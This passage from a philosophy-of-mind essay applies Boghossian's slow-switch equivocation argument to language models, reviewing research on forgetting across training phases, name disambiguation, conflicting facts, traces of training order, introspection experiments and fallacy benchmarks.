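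After the twentieth fact, the model answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly if the researchers had taught every fact by repeating a statement of it, and 46% if they had taught every fact with 24 varied examples. In a further experiment, they varied how they taught an original fact and the ten facts that followed it. Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on the original fact by about 38 percentage points, but changing how they taught the original fact made no clear difference. So whether a model keeps a fact may depend largely on what the next training phase is like.

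A fact can also leave a trace after the model stops giving it as an answer. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases, all from training on repeated statements, in which the model failed every question about a fact. Yet in the median case, the statement of the fact kept 69% of the probability it had gained when the model first learned it. This resembles the hidden trace of Clara's childhood idea of a mansion.

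Real training phases are usually less destructive. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, further trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after the models' original data cutoff. Five of the six got better at answering news questions from before the cutoff as well as after it.

These overall gains include many individual changes in both directions. One model, OLMo2-7B, went from wrong to right on 26.0% of true-or-false questions from the earlier period and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Some of these changes may just be guesses that came out differently. The researchers think the models forgot so little overall because the newer collections included many older pages. Only 30–40% of the web addresses were new. The text from two real training phases can therefore overlap a great deal, unlike the water on Peter's two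 planets.

### Two things with one name

To make Peter's mistake, a model must also treat two contents as one. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, examined how well models distinguish things that share a name. They recorded a model's internal state at the last token of a name in many sentences and checked whether the states for each person or place formed a separate group.

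Their score combines purity, the share of a group's states that belong to the right person or place, with inverse purity, the share of that person's or place's states that fall within the group. A score of 1 means the groups match the real people and places perfectly.

The five models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names, such as "Oxford", which can mean the university or the city, and 0.66 to 0.8 for things with several names, such as the rugby team known as both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

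In Llama 2 7B, the internal states for Georgia the country and Georgia the American state were mixed together when the name entered the network, but they had clearly separated by layer 8 of 32. The surrounding words separated them, as with "bat" in sentences about caves and cricket.

This is good evidence that models can distinguish two things with the same name when the context provides clues, though the models tested (GPT-2, two versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) are now old. The researchers simplified the internal states with a method that finds what best separates groups labelled in advance. The scores therefore show that the states contain the distinction, but not how much a model relies on it when it reasons.

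The word itself also continues to affect a model's internal activity. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares how much this activity overlaps when one word is used in two senses and when two words share a sense. With 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, one word in two senses produced more overlap at every layer of the three models tested. In a wider comparison of nine models, the word's influence weakened in later layers but never disappeared. This is compatible with Sakata's results, since two groups can be close together and still be separate.

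Without other clues, models tend to assume that one name means one person. In *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), five models judged whether pairs of records from the Mongol world were about the same person. Five of the pairs were about different people with identical names. Given only the names, the models got none of these pairs right, and in 24 of 25 answers they said the records were about one person. Peter makes the same assumption about Pavarotti, and Struble would call it reasonable in a normal environment.

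### True claims that add up to a false biography

Models can mix up people who share a name, even when the text they are given contains clues to who is who. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belonged to several people with Wikipedia pages. For each name, they gave models passages from these pages and asked for a biography of the person with that name.

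Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belonged to a swimmer and the death year to a man known for American football. Each claim was true of some Dick Hanley, but no single Dick Hanley fit the model's whole paragraph. Faria used numbered names to set out this fallacy.

FActScore, a common method of checking facts, could not detect this because it splits a text into separate claims and counts how many a source supports. It gave the paragraph about Hanley 100%. Chiang and Lee designed a stricter score that groups the claims a reader would take to be about one person and checks them all against a single person's page. When people graded the biographies, the stricter score was 8 to 16 percentage points lower than FActScore for the Llama and Tulu models in the study. ChatGPT handled shared names much better.

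This result is the closest of these to Peter's fallacy, but the models had information that Peter lacks. Each passage's title was in the prompt, and some titles explicitly identified this Dick Hanley as the swimmer. The mistake is more like mixing up the two Rudolphs through inattention. The facts also came from the prompt, so the experiment does not show that models confuse people they learned about in different training phases.

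### One thing in two forms

Models also make the opposite mistake, like Paul, who thinks that chats and cats are different animals. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) divided web text among as many as eight artificial versions of English. The versions had the same grammar and patterns of use and differed only in the numbers that stood for their tokens, so "apple" had one number in one version and a different number in another.

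The models learned much of the same material separately for each version, although a model could in principle learn these patterns once and use them for every version. With eight versions, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach a particular level of accuracy.

The researchers then added passages that gave the same text in two versions, like a bilingual book. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most of the conditions tested they still did not apply what they had learned from one version to the other. Paul, by contrast, would combine his beliefs about chats and cats as soon as he learned that "chat" meant cat.

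This suggests that the token strongly affects what a model learns as one thing. The two senses of "billion" share a token, so a model with few other clues would probably merge them. The experiment didn't test this, however, because it gave different tokens to words with the same meaning and never gave one token two meanings.

### Two answers about one subject

Several experiments have trained models on conflicting facts. For *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) invented 1,000 people and gave each two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as which university the person attended. They trained four models on these and on 1,000 biographies without conflicts.

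Through most of their layers, the models moved towards an answer as confidently as models that had seen only one version. In the last few layers, they became less certain as the competing answer gained probability. In GPT-2 XL, this began around layer 40 of 48. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may store the two answers.

So a model can keep two incompatible answers under one name, which gives some support to cohabitation. But both biographies were about the same person and at least one was wrong, whereas Peter's premises are both true. The researchers also trained the model on both biographies during the same phase rather than in successive phases.

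Later training also does not always replace one answer with another. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on altered versions of facts. For facts it had not known beforehand, the model gave the altered answer 55.6% of the time and neither the altered nor the correct answer 37.2% of the time.

Facts can also conflict because the world has changed. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 cases of one person replacing another in a position such as head of state or chief executive. They looked for cases in which a model preferred the former holder by default but could produce the newer name when the question included a date. These made up 4–10% of the cases in which a model had the newer fact. Adding a date to the question recovered the newer name in 61–81% of these cases.

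"The chief executive" names a role that different people fill, and its meaning stays the same when the person changes, so a model can mistakenly name last year's chief executive while having only one concept of the role. But it could still equivocate with the phrase. If it learned from an old article that a company's chief executive was a doctor, and from a newer one that the chief executive had just turned 40, it might conclude that the company had a 40-year-old doctor in charge, when the articles were about two different people. This is like the sleeping train passenger's mistake about "here".

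### Changes in training text and in a model's language

If the text in different training phases also uses words differently, models may go through something like Peter's switch without anyone intending it. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examined three large collections of web text, together covering 2013 to 2025. Documents became longer, and their mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013. Their average position in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together also moved steadily away from its 2013 position.

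The researchers also trained a separate small model on each year's text. Each model predicted text from nearby years better than text from distant ones, and later text was harder to predict than earlier text.

None of this shows that any word changed its content. People can write more about phones while meaning the same thing by "phone". Some of the changes came from how the text was gathered. In 2017, the organisation that supplied the pages expanded its coverage, which doubled or tripled the number of websites in the collections. Conversely, British writers' change to the smaller "billion" might barely affect these measurements, because they kept using the word in the same kinds of sentence.

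A model's own language can change as well. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. They define language drift by comparing how probable each response is for human writers and for the model:

drift = average over prompts x of Σ P(s | x) log [P(s | x) / π(s | x)]

Here s is a possible response, including its written reasoning, P is its probability in human writing, and π is the probability that the model produces it. If P and π are equal for every response, each logarithm is zero, and so is the drift. They proved that this kind of training sets no upper limit on drift, because it puts no direct pressure on how the model writes its reasoning. Fine-tuning on example answers does set a limit.

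This definition compares strings of words, not their meanings. A model trained on text from Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imagined community, whose text matches English only statistically, could have no drift from English by this measure even if the model's words meant something else. Conversely, a model that adopted new slang for familiar things would have some drift even though it was still talking about the same things.

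Sullivan and Koller tested small models on school mathematics problems and measured how easily other models could guess an answer from part of the written reasoning. Reinforcement learning made the Llama and Gemma models' reasoning harder to follow than fine-tuning on examples did. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems.

One of their examples may involve a change of content. A Llama model's reasoning mixed up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, and the researchers say that its terms had changed reference. But people also write "the dog" by mistake when they mean the grooming. To show that the phrase had acquired a new content, we would want to see the model use it that way consistently across many problems.

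### An experiment that would test the cross-phase case

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model combines facts about different people who share a name and are introduced in successive training phases. Researchers who invent biographies usually avoid shared names. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) gives each of its 10,000 people a unique full name, so that every question is clearly about one person. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also rules out repeated names.

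*MEMIT-Merge* (2025), which concerns a method of writing facts directly into a model's weights, comes a little closer. One of its tests uses 100 facts, all about "John Smith". The facts interfere with one another because the subject's name determines where the method stores them. But the test treats John Smith as one subject, so it does not examine whether a model draws false conclusions about two subjects with the same name.

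A direct test could begin by pretraining a small model on text that mentioned several hundred invented people. One of them, Ilan Verrick, once swam across Lake Osmer. In a second phase, researchers would train the model on text about a town where a different Ilan Verrick sang at the Corran festival. They would then ask, "Which lake did the singer at the Corran festival swim across?" If the model answered "Lake Osmer", it would probably have combined facts about the two men.

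The researchers would need some comparisons to interpret that answer:

- For some names, the same person should appear in both phases, so that joining the facts is correct.
- Some singers should have names that never appear in the first phase, to show how often the model guesses a lake.
- After the second phase, the model should answer questions about each fact separately, because a model that has forgotten the lake cannot make the mistake.
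- It should answer the two-hop questions both with and without a chain of thought.

The researchers could also vary the clues about whether a name has one bearer or two. In the strictest version, the text would contain no such clues, so the model would have no basis for treating the two kinds of name differently, and only the researchers' records would show which inferences were about one man. This version matches Boghossian's comparison between Peter and the man who never left Earth. It would show how often a model joins facts across phases when it has no reason to suspect that a name has two bearers, though it would not settle whether Boghossian is right about rationality.

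The researchers could then gradually add evidence, such as conflicting birth dates, and finally a passage that mentions both men. If the model combined facts about the two men less often as the evidence increased, it would be using information that Peter does not have. If it kept combining them after training on that passage, its mistake would be more like carelessness.

Finally, the researchers could use the substitution test from Zhang and colleagues. They would take the model's internal state for "Ilan Verrick" in a sentence about the swimmer and put it in place of the state for the name in a sentence about the singer. If the model's answers stayed the same, the model would probably be using one representation for both men. An externalist could still point to the name's two histories and say that it had two contents.

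## Whether a model can detect that a term has changed content

Peter could learn that the content of his word "water" had changed only by analysing the liquid in his glass or finding out about the move. A language model might have other ways to find out. Its internal activity might contain some sign that it learned two facts in different circumstances. It might also notice the difference when it reasons in writing, or it might consult outside sources. Internal signs and written reasoning are closest to what Boghossian meant by transparency.

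### A trace of when the model learned something

If a model could tell that it had learned two facts in different training phases, it might be more careful about combining them. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in Memory* that models carry a trace of when they learned about a name.

The researchers took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced every name with an invented one, such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on one group after another. They asked it questions such as "What does sjdhf mean?" and recorded its internal activity. They then averaged this activity for each group and plotted the six averages in two dimensions. The points lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training.

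They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity when the model had learned a name. A probe could distinguish names in the first group from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for names not used to train it. Probes were less accurate at distinguishing groups from neighbouring stages.

A researcher's probe could find the trace even if the model could not use it. To test whether the model can use it, the researchers fine-tuned a model in just two stages and then trained it to say which stage a name came from. It was right about 80% of the time on names left out of this extra training, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers do not claim that models use the trace when answering ordinary questions.

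The trace also persisted when the researchers trained the six-stage model for another 30 epochs, or passes through the data, on all six groups mixed together. Nothing in this training rewarded the model for keeping information about the order, but a probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy.

This kind of trace would be more useful for the fund and the debt than for Pavarotti. In the "billion" example, the fund appears only in the first phase and the debt only in the second, so the model could have a separate trace for each. The name "Pavarotti" would appear in both phases. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained a model on one of the earlier groups, the average for that group moved to the most recent end of the line. So the name would probably seem recent, even if the model was using a fact from the earlier phase.

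To separate the two Pavarottis, the model would need a trace for each fact about them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a similar test in which both training stages covered every person but used different questions. Probes identified a question's stage correctly only about 60% of the time, and the trace disappeared after mixed training. Each name stood for one person throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a model can detect that a name has two contents.

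### Why a date does not reveal a difference in content

Even a perfect memory for dates would not help Peter detect that his term had changed content. He already knows that he saw the man in the lake years ago and heard the singer last night, but the man who never left Earth has memories with the same dates, and that man's inference is valid. Most words keep their content from one training phase to the next, so a model can't conclude that "billion" changed content just because it learned about a fund early and a debt late.

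In the strict version of the "billion" example, the developer has removed every clue to the size of a billion. The text would then be the same, letter for letter, whether all the writers used "billion" for a thousand million or the writers of the first collection used it for a million million. If the developer also trained the model in the same way in both cases, the model would end up with the same weights.

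Let E be any evidence that the model could get from its own weights and activity, such as the reading of a probe, a level of confidence or ten pages of written reflection. Bayes's rule tells us how E should affect the odds that the word has changed its content:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | change) / P(E | no change)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It is above 1 if the evidence favours a change and below 1 if the evidence counts against one. Here it is 1, because the same weights make every piece of internal evidence equally likely in both cases. If training involves chance, the two cases still give each possible set of weights the same probability. If 1% of such words change their content, the odds of a change are 1 to 99 both before and after the model examines itself, so the probability stays at 1%.

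A better probe or a more thoughtful model would not change this, and even a researcher with the weights and the full training text would be in the same position.

A trace of the date could still help a little by letting a model detect that an inference combines facts from different phases. Suppose that words never change their content within a phase, that half of a model's inferences cross phases, and that 0.5% of all its inferences equivocate. Then 1% of the cross-phase inferences equivocate, so a model that discovers that an inference crosses phases should raise its estimate of the chance of equivocation from 0.5% to 1%. But the model cannot use the trace to identify which cross-phase inferences equivocate.

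None of this shows that a model is wrong to treat "billion" as having one content. If the prior probability of a change is 1%, the model would be right 99 times out of 100. Struble would say that it is entitled to treat the term this way until it has evidence of a change, but if the content has changed, that evidence can only come from outside the model.

### False alarms in ordinary cases

Ordinary text contains many clues to what a term refers to, so a model's internal states can be useful evidence that the term's content has changed. For example, Llama 2's internal states for "Georgia" differ depending on whether the context indicates the country or the US state. A developer might be able to build a detector that uses such differences to warn of equivocation. But if equivocation is rare, most of the warnings could be false.

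Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of a model's cross-phase inferences equivocate. The detector raises an alarm for 90% of these, but also for 10% of the inferences that do not equivocate. For 10,000 inferences, the results would be:

| | Equivocates | Does not equivocate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| No alarm | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

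Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms, or about 15.5%, are correct. An alarm is quite strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but it only raises the odds that a term has changed content from 2:98 to 18:98. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to keep its 90% hit rate and cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.8%.

If the model drew no conclusion whenever the detector raised an alarm, it would avoid 180 fallacies but miss 980 inferences that did not equivocate. It would be somewhat like Faria's thinker who worries too much about a switch despite never having left home.

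### Asking which thing a name stands for

Someone who knows both Rudolphs can avoid confusing them by asking themselves which one they mean. A model can do something similar in its written reasoning, and the GPTKB 2.0 project has had models answer this kind of question millions of times. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) describe how they built the project's database from what GPT-5.1 states as fact. They first asked the model about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the things it mentioned in its answer, and repeated this until they had 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million things.

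When GPT-5.1 mentioned something, the researchers usually relied on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to determine whether the database already had an entry for it. For example, the database had an entry for Munich, described as the capital of Bavaria. GPT-5.1 then listed "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. GPT-5-mini would see this statement and the descriptions of the most similar entries. It could choose one of them, reject them all or mark the case as uncertain. A city cannot be one of an actor's works, so the 2005 film *Munich* got its own entry.

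Hu and colleagues checked samples of these decisions by hand. The system was right in 98 of 100 cases where it had treated two uses of the same name as referring to one thing, and in all 100 where it had given the same name two entries. It kept apart 309 different things called "Faculty of Law". When it matched different names for one thing, it was right in 91 of 100 cases.

The correct splits are better evidence than the 98% figure that models can notice a difference. If only 2% of repeated names referred to something new, a system that always assumed they referred to the same thing would also be right 98% of the time. In a smaller test, Hu and colleagues chose 50 cases that needed a new entry and 50 that did not. GPT-5-mini was right on 98% of the first group and all of the second, but the new things did not necessarily share a name with an old one.

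Weaker models make more mistakes. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB Studio*, used the same method with smaller open models and found that 78% of a sample of 61 merges were correct. In most of the errors, the models confused related things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the particular god Shamash. The models kept apart all five pairs of things that share a name in the sample, but five is too few to tell us much.

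The researchers also tried a more cautious setting that let the models merge only very similar names. This raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87% but left more duplicate entries. Making a model less likely to mistake two things for one, as Peter does, may make it more likely to mistake one thing for two, as Paul does with chats and cats.

GPTKB 2.0 works because the statements contain clues about which entity they describe. The two invented men called Ilan Verrick would be harder to separate. A model could describe one as a swimmer and the other as a singer, but a single man could easily be both, so the model would have good reason to put them in one entry.

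The system also includes an explicit question about whether two uses of a name refer to the same thing. Models often have to answer questions without being asked this, and may then miss clues they could have used. Llama 2 combined the lives of two men called Dick Hanley even though the titles in its prompt distinguished them.

### Equivocation in someone else's argument

Researchers have also tested models on arguments that contain fallacies, including equivocation. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents LoFa, a benchmark that measures whether a bad argument can persuade a model to give up a correct answer.

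The test starts with a factual question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. If the model answers correctly, the researchers give it a false claim with no supporting argument. If the model doesn't accept the claim, they present up to three fallacious arguments for it and ask the original question again after each one. The model passes if it never switches to the wrong answer, so it also passes if it says it is unsure.

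DeepSeek-V3 resisted equivocation 86.8% of the time, GPT-4 79.5% and Llama-3.1-405B only 29.4%. Larger Llama models resisted most fallacies better than smaller ones, but size made little difference with equivocation. The 8-billion-parameter version resisted it 26.4% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version 20.3%. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

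Reasoning in writing seems to help. On one of the four sets of questions, GPT-4 resisted most types of fallacy better, typically by 7 to 13 percentage points, when the researchers told it to reason step by step.

But a model can pass this test without noticing any equivocation, because it may just be very confident that the answer is oxygen. Other benchmarks ask models to name the fallacy in an argument, which is closer to detecting an equivocation. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, gave six models short examples of 13 kinds of fallacy. The models picked the right name for 56–63% of the examples when given only a list of names, and for 64–73% when the prompt also described typical patterns of each fallacy.

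In both benchmarks, a reader who knows the language can usually tell from the text that an argument has used a word in two senses. The benchmarks can therefore show how carefully a model reads, but they do not put it in Peter's position, because his argument looks the same as a valid one.

### Whether models can inspect their own contents

Perhaps a model could compare the contents of its words without relying on clues in the text, but this would require some form of introspection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on such models, describes the evidence as mixed on whether they have special access to their own inner states.

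Many of the experiments use a method called concept injection. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity that is associated with a concept, such as bread, and add it to the model's activity while the model processes an unrelated text. Then they ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this with 821 concepts on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer where detection worked best, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses. Neither model reported one in control runs without an injection. But the models were much worse at identifying the injected concept. Qwen's rate of correct answers was at most 13.9% at any layer. When it named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" about three-quarters of the time.

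Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened without reliably knowing what it is. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that models can detect equivocation by introspection. To find out that two uses of "billion" differ in content, a model would have to compare their contents, not just notice that something was odd.

After a slow switch, there may not even be anything odd to notice. An injection disturbs the model's normal activity, but training changes what is normal, so a model trained on the second collection of text processes "billion" in the way it learned there. Similarly, Peter felt nothing strange when he talked about "water" after years on Twin Earth.

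Other experiments suggest that models can report more. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked three smaller models to say where. The models chose the right place 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. They did worse than chance when the injected patterns were random but of the same size, so they were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. The researchers also identified small groups of components that affected whether a model reported a change and which place it chose. However, locating a change is easier than determining whether two contents are the same.

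Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a stricter standard in *Can LLMs Introspect?* Under this standard, a model must not be able to pass a test of introspection by using clues in the input. The test must also show that the model represents its own states and does not merely respond to them. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number got too large, but we would not say it was introspecting.

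Singh and colleagues added a condition to the injection experiment in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported that someone had injected a thought. Even when they had the option of saying that the prompt was responsible, the models could not reliably tell prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that noticing something unusual is not enough to prove introspection, but they do not conclude that the models are incapable of it.

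*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports an even more negative result. None of eight models from seven families answered better than chance when asked whether researchers had altered its internal activity. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer partly distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones, scoring 0.647 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

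A model's activity can contain information that the model does not report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. Early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B, a probe could identify the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, but this fell to 37.7% when the researchers altered a different layer.

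Rubin and colleagues also found that a probe did better than chance on an untrained network with random weights. Inferring that a model knows something because a probe succeeds is therefore risky. The same caution applies to the trace of training order, which the model could report only after extra training.

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that a model's statements about itself do not count as introspection, because they depend on public text that could just as well support claims about another system. Suppose a model writes, "By 'billion' I always mean a thousand million." It may have based this on what it has read about how people use the word. If so, it would have equally good grounds for saying the same about any other model that had learned from similar text. A person who asks themselves which Rudolph they have in mind does not seem to rely on this kind of evidence.

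Zakharova also argues that current models lack a subject that persists over time, so there is no one to introspect. If this is right, it is a problem for treating a model as a thinker like Peter. But an argument the model has written could still contain an equivocation.

### What outside sources could reveal

When reflection fails, a model or its developer can look for evidence elsewhere. Linguists already study how words change by using dated texts. They usually represent a word by the contexts where it appears in each period and measure how much that representation changes between periods, as *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026) explains. Historians of science can use similar methods to trace technical terms. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) reports that prompting a chat model for judgments about a word's sense is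 promising, but that models designed to represent words in context still do better with subtle changes over short periods.

These methods can detect a change in content only if it also changes how people use the word. They might therefore miss the change in "billion", and they would find nothing in the strict version of the example.

A statement about usage, such as Harold Wilson's announcement about "billion", would be more helpful. The developer would also need to know where each fact came from. If a training record linked the fund to a British document from 1950, someone could check what its writer meant by "3 billion". GPTKB 2.0 would not help, because its statements have no references and it does not track how facts change over time.

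A model with a trace of its training order might supply some of this information itself. Suppose the developer told it that "billion" meant 10¹² in the first phase and 10⁹ in the second. If the model could identify each item's phase with 80% accuracy, and its mistakes were independent, it would place both the fund and the debt correctly about 64% of the time. It could then convert the amounts and correct its conclusion. A good training record would be more reliable than the model's own estimates of the phase, which would help only in combination with what the developer told it.

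Outside sources would also make an imperfect detector useful. In the example with 10,000 inferences, checking only the 1,160 alarms would catch 180 of the 200 equivocations, if the sources were right each time. That might be worthwhile if each check took little effort.

Boghossian could accept all of this, since he never denied that Peter could discover his mistake by investigating. If a model has to consult a parliamentary record or a training log, then like Peter, it cannot know a priori that its inference was invalid. It is less obvious what counts as outer experience for a model, but a natural answer is anything that reaches it from outside, including prompts, search results and its training text.

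On this view, a model may be using empirical knowledge even when it doesn't look anything up. If it recalls that "billion" has two senses, it is like a person who once read this in an encyclopedia. GPT-5-mini could tell the film *Munich* from the city only because it had learned about actors and cities from text. Once a model knows that a word has two senses, it can perhaps work out by reflection which one it is using. But it first has to learn that there are two, which Peter never learned.
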